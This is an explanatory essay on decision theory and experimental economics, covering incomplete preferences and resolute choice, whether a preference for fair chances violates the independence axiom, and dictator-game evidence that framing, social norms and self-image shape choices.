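In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) points out that the conclusions of coherence arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. He adds that an assumption crucial to the case for completeness is probably false. He proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier.

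Both schemes fail under the rule. In the two-step version, Ann has given up (10, 2), so she won't take (9, 2). In the longer one, if she refuses (2, 10) at offer 3, she won't accept (1, 10) at offer 4, so she can safely refuse offer 3. If she refuses (9, 2) at offer 1, she won't accept (8, 2) at offer 2. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to (10, 2) or (2, 10), neither of which is worse than (9, 2), so she no longer needs to take precautions.

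Gustafsson answers that (10, 2) shouldn't matter when Ann chooses between (2, 10) and (9, 2), because she can no longer have it and its past availability is a sunk cost. He treats the rule as a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when one would otherwise choose differently. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed resolute choice, saw it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes the psychological feasibility of resolute choice as a fundamental problem, since it isn't clear what would make the later self cooperate.

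Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. Some are easy to reject. If the plan requires Ann to choose what she likes less at the time, following it looks irrational. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids exploitation only by abandoning the preferences in dispute, which is what the argument concludes she should do. Thornley needs a milder version, in which Ann sticks to her plan only as long as she doesn't prefer to leave it. Gustafsson claims only that it wouldn't be irrational for her to deviate from such a plan. That may be true, but it wouldn't be irrational for her to stick to it either, and if she does, nobody can exploit her. His argument works only if rationality must guarantee that she isn't exploited, and it isn't enough that she is free to adopt a policy that protects her. This seems a demanding requirement, and it makes the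 case for completeness weaker than the case against circular preferences, where the milder rule gives no protection.

People who face such choices in life often have further reasons not to switch. Nien-hê Hsieh notes that somebody who keeps moving between law and music never gets what makes either career worth choosing. Chang holds that a person who commits herself to one of two options that are on a par creates a new reason to stay with it. Broome allows that a person may change her mind and end up worse off, provided she now disowns her earlier choice, but he finds it puzzling if she endorses both choices at once. These replies suit careers and friendships better than they suit Ann's swaps, which involve no commitment.

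*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a general version of the rule. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argued that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen's agent considers the plans that are acceptable to her now and picks any that was not worse than another of them earlier. He proves that if she plans ahead this way, she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events occur between her choices.

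Some readers suspected that the rule covertly completes Ann's preferences. After she has given up (10, 2) for (2, 10), she will always refuse (9, 2), just as if she preferred (2, 10) to it. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked that direction arbitrarily. He also proves that if options turn up that Ann had not foreseen, the rule can fill only a limited number of gaps in her preferences, however many choices she makes.

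If Ann had never owned (10, 2), she might accept (9, 2) in exchange for (2, 10). So her choice between the same two options can depend on what she turned down earlier, and no single utility function over what she and Ben end up with can describe that.

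## Whether a preference for fair chances breaks expected utility

A person may also care whether someone who got nothing had a chance of getting something. Suppose a parent has one indivisible treat and two children who want it equally. She may not mind which child gets it but, like many parents, would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. No expected utility function over who gets the treat can represent these preferences.

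Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, asked what such a parent would do after the coin landed.

The conflict takes two lines to show:

u(toss) = ½·u(first child gets it) + ½·u(second child gets it)

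u(toss) ≤ the larger of u(first child gets it) and u(second child gets it)

The toss's expected utility is an average of the utilities of the other two options, so it can't be higher than both. If the parent cares equally about the children, all three options have the same utility. She might then toss a coin, but she wouldn't go to any trouble to find one.

This follows from the independence axiom. She is indifferent between the first child getting the treat and the second child getting it, so giving it to the first child instead of the second on tails shouldn't change the value of the toss. But then the first child gets the treat however the coin lands.

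Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, locate the difference in the children's chances, which a list of final outcomes leaves out:

| Option | Heads | Tails | First child's chance | Second child's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first child | First | First | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to the second child | Second | Second | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | First | Second | 1/2 | 1/2 |

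One suggestion is that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a treat is worth more than half as much as a certain treat. Suppose a parent has one treat for two children, and a chance *p* of getting it is worth √p to each child. Tossing a coin is then worth about 0.71 to each child, or 1.41 in total, compared with 1 if the parent simply picks a child.

### Equal chances and equal results

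Economists call equality of people's chances before a draw ex ante fairness, and equality of what they have afterwards ex post fairness. The parent can achieve only the ex ante kind, because whatever she does, one child will go without. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine 2010, published 2012) studies people who have a stake in the draw themselves and may want both kinds.

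In their example, Ann likes getting 8 while Ben gets 5, written (8, 5), at least as much as each of them getting 7, written (7, 7). Now suppose a coin toss gives Ann 1,000 and Ben nothing on heads, and Ann can choose only what happens on tails. She may now prefer (7, 7) on tails, since heads already favours her so heavily. This change would violate independence, because the result on heads is the same whichever division she chooses.

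Ann would choose this way if, for instance, her utility were the square root of her own expected payoff plus 0.4 times the square root of Ben's:

| Option | Ann's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5) for certain | 8 | 5 | 3.72 |
| (7, 7) for certain | 7 | 7 | 3.70 |
| (1000, 0) on heads, (8, 5) on tails | 504 | 2.5 | 23.08 |
| (1000, 0) on heads, (7, 7) on tails | 503.5 | 3.5 | 23.19 |

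If she instead averaged the square roots of the actual payoffs, (1000, 0) would add the same amount to each gamble's value, and she would still prefer (8, 5).

Fudenberg and Levine's definition of ex ante fairness is very weak, since a single reversal like this satisfies it. But any such reversal violates independence. So the models of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, and Charness and Rabin can't represent a concern for fair chances if we evaluate gambles by averaging the utilities of their outcomes.

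We could apply those functions to people's expected payoffs instead. This allows for ex ante fairness but ignores ex post fairness. In the earlier example, one coin toss gives Ann and Ben the same payoff and the other gives them opposite payoffs. Their expected payoffs are the same in both, so a function of expected payoffs implies that Ann is indifferent between the two tosses, although many people would prefer to win or lose together.

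Fudenberg and Levine proved that this second problem is general. They considered an agent whose attitude to her own gambles doesn't depend on whether her wins coincide with the other person's. Suppose this agent, Ann, wants to share Ben's fate, and Ben wins if a coin lands heads. She would then rather win on heads than on tails. By that assumption, she must still prefer to win on heads when Ben wins on tails. But then she prefers opposite fates to winning together on tails, which contradicts her wish to share his fate. The proof otherwise assumes only that her preferences are transitive and that it doesn't matter which side of the coin we call heads.

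For Fehr and Schmidt's function with α above β, the choices are these:

| How we evaluate a gamble | Ex ante fairness | Ex post fairness | Independence | Own risks judged separately from others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the utilities of the outcomes | Yes or no: no | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take the utility of the expected payoffs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mix the two methods | Yes | Yes | No | No |

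Averaging the utilities therefore rules out ex ante fairness. Mixing the methods lets Ann care about both kinds of fairness, but how much risk she takes with her own money then depends on what happens to Ben.

### A weight on equal chances

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, worked out which conditions on a person's preferences lead to the mixture. His example is a pair of brothers who love football. One of them finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or toss a coin with his brother for it. The value of a gamble to him is

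V = δ·U(expected allocation) + (1 − δ)·(expected U)

where U is Fehr and Schmidt's function and δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on equal chances as opposed to equal results.

Suppose the ticket is a payoff of 1 and the finder has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. If he keeps the ticket, he is ahead by 1 and his utility is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If he tosses, each brother's expected payoff is 0.5, and because these are equal, the finder's utility from them is also 0.5. But the actual result will be unequal. His utility will be 0.4 if he wins and −1 if he loses, an average of −0.3. The toss is therefore worth 0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ), and he prefers it to keeping the ticket when δ is above 0.875.

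When α is larger than β, the general condition for sharing the chance is

δ ≥ (1 + α − β)/(α + β)

The threshold is above 1 when β is below 1/2, so someone who wouldn't split a sum of money equally won't toss for the ticket either. When β is above 1/2, the threshold rises with α, because losing the toss is worse for someone who hates being behind. At an α of 4 and a β of 0.6, the threshold is 0.957.

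Saito keeps only a limited form of independence, in which mixing two gambles with the same perfectly equal allocation, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged. He also assumes that a gamble is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on both equality of chances and equality of results. An experimenter who knows α and β can measure δ with one more question. Suppose a subject is indifferent between a certain loss of 0.4 for both people and a coin toss that leaves her with 0 and the other person with either 1 or −1. If her α is 1 and her β is 0.6, her δ is 0.5.

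### People who choose the coin

In *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013) tested whether people ever prefer a gamble to both of its possible results. Each participant could take more money, take less money so that another person got more, or toss a coin between the two. About 28% chose the coin toss. In a parallel experiment, the alternative to the extra money was a coffee mug for the participant, and only 6% chose the coin toss.

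Sandroni and colleagues got similar results when tossing cost money, which suggests that participants weren't tossing just because they were exactly indifferent. The results were also similar when the recipient was a charity that knew nothing about the choice, so people weren't simply trying to look good to the recipient. Saito describes an experiment by the same three economists in which 60 subjects could keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let chance decide. A quarter of them let chance decide.

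This is strong evidence against expected utility over payoffs, but weaker evidence for Saito's explanation. Under Fehr and Schmidt's guess about the population, only the 40% of people with a β of 0.6 could prefer the coin. For a quarter of all people to choose it, well over half of that group would need a δ of at least 0.875, and so care very little about equal results. The idea that somebody envies the Red Cross is also odd. Some participants may have used the coin to avoid responsibility for a selfish choice, a motive that Sandroni and colleagues mention.

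Other experiments show that recipients care about chances too. Sandroni and colleagues cite an ultimatum experiment by Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels (2005), in which responders rejected unfair offers more often after a biased lottery. Saito lists several other experiments in which a considerable number of dictators gave the other person an equal chance of winning a prize.

### A treat won fairly

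In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposed a way to keep both the parent's preference and expected utility. Handing the treat to one child is unfair to the other, but tossing a coin for it is not, so a treat won in a toss is a different outcome from a treat handed over. Suppose the parent gives the fair outcomes a utility of 1 and the unfair ones 0.8. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is more than the 0.8 from handing the treat over, so she can prefer the toss without violating independence.

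One objection to this defence is that it can reconcile any choice with expected utility, as in the earlier example of $10 from a man who insulted you. The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* adds that if outcomes are limited to amounts of money or numbers of lives, the axiom rules out some choices, but people often violate it.

Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness easily passes this test, but the day of the week on which a coin landed does not. This is a good answer to the objection that any preference can be made to satisfy independence by redescribing the outcomes. But it means we can't apply the axiom until we decide which differences are worth caring about, and people who disagree about that will disagree about who has violated independence.

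There is also a technical difficulty, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. If one of the outcomes is "the first child wins a fair toss", the parent would have to rank a lottery that makes this outcome certain. No such lottery can exist, because a toss that one child is certain to win isn't fair.

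A toss that favours one child by 60 to 40 is also less fair than an even one but fairer than no toss, so it needs its own outcomes with their own utilities. If an outcome's utility may depend in any way on the chances that led to it, even Saito's formula becomes an expected utility, with the utility of each outcome defined as (1 − δ) times its ordinary utility plus δ times the utility of the expected allocation. So Broome and Saito can describe the same person, and the useful question is how her utility depends on the chances.

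Another defence of the axiom is that the parent's preference may be too weak to count. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a 2010 post by Academian, who suggested that utility should represent only preferences strong enough for the agent to give up some probability of something important. It is plausible that a preference for tossing a coin is weaker than that when a treat is at stake, but less so for a scarce kidney or a place in a military draft. The participants who paid to toss also show that the preference can be strong enough to affect choices.

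### Tossing again

Suppose the first child wins the coin toss. The parent still has one treat and two children who want it equally. If tossing the coin was better than handing over the treat before the first toss, it should still be better now, so she should toss again. By the same reasoning, she should toss again after every result, and neither child will ever get the treat.

Machina replied that the parent has no reason to ignore the first toss. The second child ran a risk and lost, and in Machina's view that risk is still relevant after the toss because the child has borne it. A parent who takes it into account gives the first child the treat.

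Bradley and Stefánsson add that if the parent tosses again only when the first child wins, the second child's overall chance is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the first child's is 1/4, so tossing again would destroy the equality she wanted. This argument applies to a parent who favours the loser once, but not to one who always tosses twice, since each child then still has an even chance. They also mention another reason not to toss again, which covers both cases, that the treat belongs to the first child once that child has won.

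They consider a harder case with three people. A decision-maker can give a good to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide whether Bobbie or a third person, Gill, gets a slightly smaller amount. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. But once Bobbie has won, the decision-maker can no longer spread the chances, and giving the full amount to Robbie would do more good. If she acts on whatever seems best at the moment, she abandons her plan. If she foresees this, she gives the good to Robbie from the start and never gets the fairer arrangement. If she is resolute, she tosses the coin and keeps to the result.

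Bradley and Stefánsson think the decision-maker has a reason to be resolute, because going back on the toss would take away the benefit of the chance she gave to Bobbie and Gill. This is easy to accept for Bobbie, but it is less clear that Gill, who lost, still has a benefit to take away.

Many people don't follow Machina's advice. In the basic problem in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), one of twenty lottery tickets wins a prize. One household already holds the ten red tickets, and the subject divides the ten blue ones between that household and another. Most people give all ten to the second household, which makes the chances equal. They then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again. Most now split them equally. This gives the first household an overall chance of 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%, the same imbalance as in Bradley and Stefánsson's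 calculation.

If these people cared about the overall chances and had merely failed to control themselves, they should have wanted to remove the opportunity to change their minds. About 40% of subjects strictly preferred to commit, while about 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible. But the people most likely to switch disproportionately wanted flexibility. Many subjects also gave instructions in advance to divide the tickets again if one of the second household's tickets was going to win. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is that whenever you have to divide something between people with equal claims, you should divide it equally. Someone with this attitude doesn't regret the second division, even though it makes the overall chances unequal.

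### Whether a rational agent must obey independence

The parent who keeps tossing illustrates the main argument for the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* credits the strongest form of this argument to the economist Peter Hammond, who published it in 1988. Hammond assumed that a rational agent carries out her plans, and that her choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call the second assumption consequentialism, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. Hammond showed that an agent who meets both assumptions must satisfy independence.

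An agent who violates the axiom can lose money. In Allais's example, someone might prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets out of a hundred to $2,400 on 34, but prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before the draw, she pays a dollar to switch from the $2,400 gamble to the $2,500 one. She then learns that her ticket is one of the 34, so she pays another dollar to switch back to the $2,400, which she could have had without paying anything. *The Allais Paradox*, an older essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this kind of reversal to argue that departing from expected utility always leads to some loss.

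*On The Independence Axiom* accepts Hammond's proof but objects that an agent can avoid the loss by giving up consequentialism instead of independence. If she makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it, nobody can sell her the switch back. This is the resolute choice discussed under incomplete preferences. The essay originally also recommended planning around one's future changes of mind, but it now concedes Elliott Thornley's point that someone who does this can still pay for what she could have kept for free.

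The essay's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters. The agent maximises the long-run growth of her wealth, and values a bet differently depending on whether gains multiply or add up. One commenter doubted that this violates independence, because someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth would make much the same bets and satisfies the axiom. The essay's reply is that the two agents differ when gains add up, because the growth maximiser is then neutral toward risk. But being neutral toward a bet that could cost half one's wealth is a strange way to pursue growth, so fairness seems the better argument against the axiom.

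Defenders also raise Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. The objection is stronger here than it was against incomplete preferences, because someone who violates independence may have to carry out a plan that she would reject if she considered only her remaining options.

The essay's answer is that the parent's preference was always about the whole course of events, so she has nothing to overcome. But then she values her remaining options partly by what might have happened, and a defender of expected utility can include that in the description of the outcome. Both sides can therefore approve of the parent who tosses once and keeps to the result. They still disagree about whether past chances should matter when nobody else is involved. A parent's obligation to a child who won a toss is easy to understand, but it is harder to see why a finished gamble should matter to someone choosing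 between sums of money.

### Groups that act as one agent

Scott Garrabrant took the argument further in 2022, calling the concept of expected utility maximisation "a mistake". He objected to the assumption that an agent who observes something should stop caring about how things would have gone otherwise. In his alternative, geometric rationality, the value of a gamble is the geometric mean of its expected utilities under several utility functions. For two functions with equal weight, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities. If the functions represent the two children, tossing a coin for the treat scores √(½ × ½) = ½, while giving it to either child scores √(1 × 0) = 0. An agent that maximised the lower of the two expected utilities would also prefer the toss.

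In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. With invented utilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
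| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston. Since it is, they plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, because he already gains so much from the plan. This violates independence, but Garrabrant denies that anyone could exploit them. If Bob doesn't get the job, they move to Atlanta as agreed and won't pay to switch to Boston.

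Richard Ngo made a related argument in 2025. If Alice and Bob merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, that agent can't also value fairness between them, because it will never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. But Ngo also pointed out that agreeing to toss a coin leaves the loser with a strong incentive to break the agreement. In Garrabrant's example, Bob has the same incentive once the job falls through, because he has given up Boston for a chance that came to nothing and would gain by renegotiating.

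A defender of independence could reply that the couple should choose their weights once, taking California into account, and maximise expected utility from then on. With a weight of 0.65 on Alice's utility and 0.35 on Bob's, California is worth 0.61, Atlanta 0.425 and Boston 0.40. They would go to California if they could and to Atlanta otherwise, as Garrabrant recommends, and they would satisfy the axiom. With equal weights, the parent could use a toss to break the tie, though she wouldn't give anything up to have one.

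This reply works if the couple can foresee what might happen to them. If they had settled their weights before anyone mentioned California, they might have chosen equal ones, which favour Boston over Atlanta by 0.40 to 0.35. Alice could not then have claimed anything in return when Bob's prospects improved. Ngo worries that real agents can never consider every possibility in advance, so merging on fixed weights is a serious risk for whichever agent later events turn out worse for.

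## Choices that follow rules, self-image and wording

The parent who tosses a coin for a treat cares about how the result comes about as well as who gets what. Many people seem to care about more than the outcome even when chance plays no part. In several experiments, people chose differently between the same amounts of money depending on what else they could have done, who would find out, or what the experimenter called the options. No utility function that depends only on final payoffs can explain this.

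### An extra option

In an ordinary dictator game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested what happens when a more selfish choice is available. He gave each student $5 and the dictators another $5. In the baseline, a dictator could give the other student any part of the second $5. In the other versions, she could also take money from the other student.

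| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose Ann gives $1 in the baseline. She would rather have $9 while the other student has $6 than $10 while he has $5. If she ranks only final payoffs, she might take $1 when that option is added, but she won't switch to giving nothing, because she could already give nothing in the baseline and liked it less. Yet the share of givers fell by 36 percentage points, and Capraro and colleagues report that only 20% of dictators took the dollar. Some people who would have given in the baseline must therefore have switched to giving nothing.

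That last part of the shift could be chance, since the baseline had only 24 people. But the functions of payoffs in the earlier sections also rule out the rest of the shift, because under all of them someone who prefers giving to keeping won't prefer taking to giving. The whole drop in giving is therefore evidence against these functions, and it is statistically significant.

List thinks that the option to take money changes what people expect of a dictator. In the baseline, a dictator who gives nothing looks entirely selfish, but if she could also have taken $5, giving nothing is the midpoint of her range. In the last version, both students had earned their money by sorting mail for a charity. Two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took anything, although the possible final payoffs were the same as in the previous version.

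### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked dictators to divide $10 and then let them take $9 and leave instead. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been anything to divide. On payoffs alone, a selfish dictator does better by keeping the $10, and one who cares about the recipient does better by keeping $9 and giving $1. Still, 20 of 61 dictators left, including 17 of the 43 who had just decided to give something.

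The dictators might have left because they wanted to escape a hard decision, wanted fewer options, or thought the experimenter wanted them to leave. To test this, Dana and colleagues ran another version in which recipients never heard about the game, and any gift reached them as an unexplained addition to their pay for an earlier task. Those motives should have been just as strong in this version, but only 1 of 24 dictators left. Most dictators who leave the ordinary game therefore seem to be avoiding what the recipient would think of them.

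Dana and colleagues suggest a function much like the taxi passenger's. If a dictator gives *m* and thinks the recipient expects *e*, her utility is

u = (10 − m) − k·|e − m|

where *k* measures how much she minds missing his expectation. If he expects 5, keeping everything is worth 10 − 5k to her, so she would rather leave with $9 when *k* is above 0.2. When *k* is above 1, she gives 5 if she has to play, and leaving is worth 4 more to her than that. The formula therefore implies that everyone who gives for this reason would leave if she could. But 26 of the 43 intended givers stayed, and 13 of the 24 dictators in the secret version gave something, so many dictators must also care about the recipient.

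In 2012 the economists Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let dictators skip the game and keep the full amount. They distinguished willing sharers, who play and share, from non-sharers, who keep everything either way, and reluctant sharers, who share if they have to play but skip the game if they can. Many people were reluctant sharers, and some paid to avoid the game. The economists represent people's preferences with a function u(D, x, y), where *x* and *y* are the two payoffs and *D* is 1 if the person had a chance to share and 0 if she didn't. This function describes the behaviour accurately but doesn't explain why some people would rather not have the chance to share.

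Reluctant sharing also occurs outside the laboratory. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier found that fewer people opened the door to a charity collector if a flier had announced the visit a day earlier. When the flier included a box to tick to decline the visit, giving also fell, but the fall was significant only for small donations. One would expect this if many small donors give mainly because somebody is standing in front of them.

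### Lying for money

In 2005 Uri Gneezy published an experiment in which one player, the sender, told another which of two options would earn the other player more. Only the sender knew the amounts. Different subjects chose between the same options directly, as dictators. Receivers followed about 80% of the messages, so Gneezy carried out the dictators' choices with a probability of 80% to make the two games comparable. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, list the results (the chooser's payoff comes first):

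| Honest option | Selfish option | Senders who lied to get the selfish option | Dictators who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 91% |

In every row, people were much less willing to lie for the money than to take it. A fixed aversion to lying isn't enough to explain the senders' behaviour, because fewer of them lied in the second row, where the lie cost the receiver $10, than in the first, although the sender gained $1 in both. But fewer dictators took the money in the second row too. If senders and dictators had similar preferences, about 55%, 40% and 57% of the people who wanted the selfish option in the three rows were willing to lie for it. In 2009 the economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued that Gneezy's data fit a population of two kinds of people: those who never lie and those who lie whenever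 they prefer the result.

Battigalli and colleagues show that guilt over the receiver's disappointment can explain the order of the three rates of lying. They concede that explaining the difference between senders and dictators probably also requires a dislike of lying itself. Other experiments support this, because some people won't tell a lie even when it would earn both players more money.

What people count as lying seems to depend on the setting. Battigalli and colleagues quote the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who lied to an opponent about his cards after a hand was over. Hellmuth writes that he never lies outside poker but considers what he did part of bluffing. A term for lying in the utility function would need an exception for him, based on the customs of poker.

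### Renaming the options

Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) changed only the names of the options in their trade-off game, in which one person chooses between two divisions of money among herself and two others. One division is equal, and the other is unequal but has a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the instructions called it "more generous" and the equal division "less generous", and more chose the equal division when the instructions called it "more fair". The payoffs can't explain this change, even if some subjects just followed what they took to be a hint from the experimenter.

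Capraro and colleagues collect similar results from other games. People cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma when the choices are labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B. Responders in an ultimatum game refuse more often when the instructions describe refusing as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they describe it as "reducing the proposer's payoff". Cooperation also depends on whether experimenters call the dilemma "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". This last result is weaker evidence about preferences, because the name may change what a player expects her partner to do. This problem doesn't arise in the dictator game or the trade-off game, where the player doesn't have to predict anyone else's choice.

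The well-known finding that dictators are more generous in the "take" frame of the dictator game has not held up. In this frame, the money starts with the recipient, or the two share it, and the dictator decides how much to take. Unlike List's extra option, the frame doesn't change the possible final divisions. Two teams found the effect, but four others did not. There is better evidence that moral words in the instructions affect choices, which Capraro and colleagues consider generally accepted.

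### A term for social norms

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) proposed to add a term for what people consider appropriate:

u = v(money) + γ·N(action)

*N* is how appropriate society considers an action, and γ (gamma) is how much the person cares about this. To measure *N*, Krupka and Weber asked people to rate how appropriate each available action was and paid them for matching the most common rating. This gave the raters a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

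Raters considered an equal split the most appropriate choice. They judged giving nothing much less harshly when the dictator could also have taken money, and they judged leaving the game much less harshly than staying and keeping everything. With invented ratings between −1 and 1, a γ of 2, and the second $5 as the money at stake, we can see how this accounts for List's result:

| Action | Rating in the baseline | Utility in the baseline | Rating if taking is possible | Utility if taking is possible |
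|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Give nothing | −0.8 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Take $1 | | | −0.9 | 4.2 |

This dictator gives $2.50 in the baseline and nothing when she could have taken $1. Her concern for norms is the same in both cases, and only the ratings differ.

The model assumes that people follow other people's norms instead of their own. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who buys a vegan meal for $10 instead of a steak for $5, even though she may know that most people find the steak perfectly appropriate. In 2021 Capraro and Matjaž Perc therefore replaced *N* with a person's own view of what is right, and Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina included both terms. People's own views tend to favour the choices that the payoff models explain by social preferences. In one study 81% of subjects thought cooperating was the right thing to do in a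 prisoner's dilemma, and in another 92% of proposers and 72% of responders thought the same of an equal offer in the ultimatum game.

### How one looks

The dictators who paid to leave cared about how they looked to the recipient. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006) model such a concern by adding a reputation term to the direct benefit of an action:

u = direct benefit + v·(g·generosity − h·greed)

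Here "generosity" and "greed" are what observers infer about the person from her action and what it pays, *g* and *h* are how much she cares about each inference, and *v* is the chance that anyone sees her. A paid blood donor looks less generous and more interested in money, which could explain why paying donors sometimes reduces donations.

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) used a similar idea to explain why so many dictators give exactly half and so few give slightly less. In their model, a dictator who gives 45% keeps only a little more money, but shows that she isn't the kind of person who shares equally. They also ran dictator games in which chance sometimes overruled the dictator and gave the recipient a fixed amount close to nothing. A recipient who got that amount couldn't tell whether the dictator or chance had chosen it. As the model predicts, many dictators chose to give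 exactly that amount.

People also care how they see themselves. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let dictators find out, for free by clicking a button, whether the option that paid them more would hurt the recipient. Many chose not to know, and fair choices became less common. Someone who cared only about payoffs would have no reason to refuse free information that might change her choice, but someone who wants to think well of herself may prefer not to know whether her choice hurts the recipient.

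But concern for one's image doesn't explain everything. In *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, van de Ven and Villeval (2015) added an observer to Gneezy's game. Senders lied just as often when the observer learned who they were or could expose their lies to the receiver. In the die-rolling experiments described earlier, by contrast, people reported differently when an observer could see the true number. The observer in van de Ven and Villeval's game gained from the sender's lies, so senders may not have expected him to disapprove. That wouldn't explain why they lied just as often when the receiver might find out.

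### Choosing which options to have

Someone who pays to leave a dictator game prefers a smaller set of options, or menu, to a larger one. Saito (2015), in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness*, makes such preferences the starting point. In his model, a person first chooses a menu in private and then picks an option from it in public. If there is one other person, and utility is linear in money, picking *x* for herself and *y* for him is worth

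w·x + y + p·w·(X − x) − s·(Y − y)

where *X* is the most she could have had from this menu and *Y* the most he could have had. The number *w* is how much she values her own money relative to his, and *s* is her shame at giving him less than she could have. If *p* is positive, she takes pride in having passed up money, and if it is negative, passing it up is painful because she is tempted to take it.

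Suppose Ann has a *w* of 2, a *p* of 0 and an *s* of 1.5, and must either keep $10 or split it equally. She splits it, because splitting is worth 15 and keeping it is worth only 20 − 7.5 = 12.5. The 7.5 is subtracted because the recipient could have had $5. But taking $9 and leaving is worth 18, because she feels no shame when she has only one option. If she could choose between the two divisions in private, she would keep the $10, which would then be worth 20.

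Temptation also seems to matter. Saito cites an experiment by Jawwad Noor and Linxia Ren in which dictators gave away 65% of the money on average when the experimenters paid everyone a month later, but only 38% when they paid immediately.

The formula can't explain List's result, though. *X* and *Y* are the same for every option on a menu, so they don't affect which one Ann picks. She picks the option with the highest value of (1 − p)·w·x + (1 + s)·y, so adding an option to take $1 can't make her switch from giving to keeping. Saito acknowledges this limitation and explains that, in return, a person's choices uniquely determine the strength of her altruism, shame, and pride or temptation. An earlier model by David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski allows such a switch, but in that model choices don't uniquely determine a person's shame.

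### Utility over descriptions

The most general proposal is to attach utility to descriptions of what happens. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, start with a language, meaning a set of sentences that might matter to a player. A complete and consistent description in that language is a situation, and the utility function gives each situation a number. Suppose Ben wants his marriage proposal to surprise Ann. His utility is 1 if he proposes when she doesn't expect it or waits when she does, and 0 otherwise. If the sentences cover only what each player does, the result is an ordinary game. If they also cover beliefs, the game can include guilt or surprise. Capraro and colleagues suggest that sentences with words such as "generous" and "fair" could explain the trade-off game.

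A language can also leave out small differences. A shopper whose language has only the price ranges "in the fifties" and "in the sixties" doesn't care whether something costs $59.98 or $59.99, but does care whether it costs $59.99 or $60. Capraro and colleagues apply the same idea to Allais's problem. In their version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

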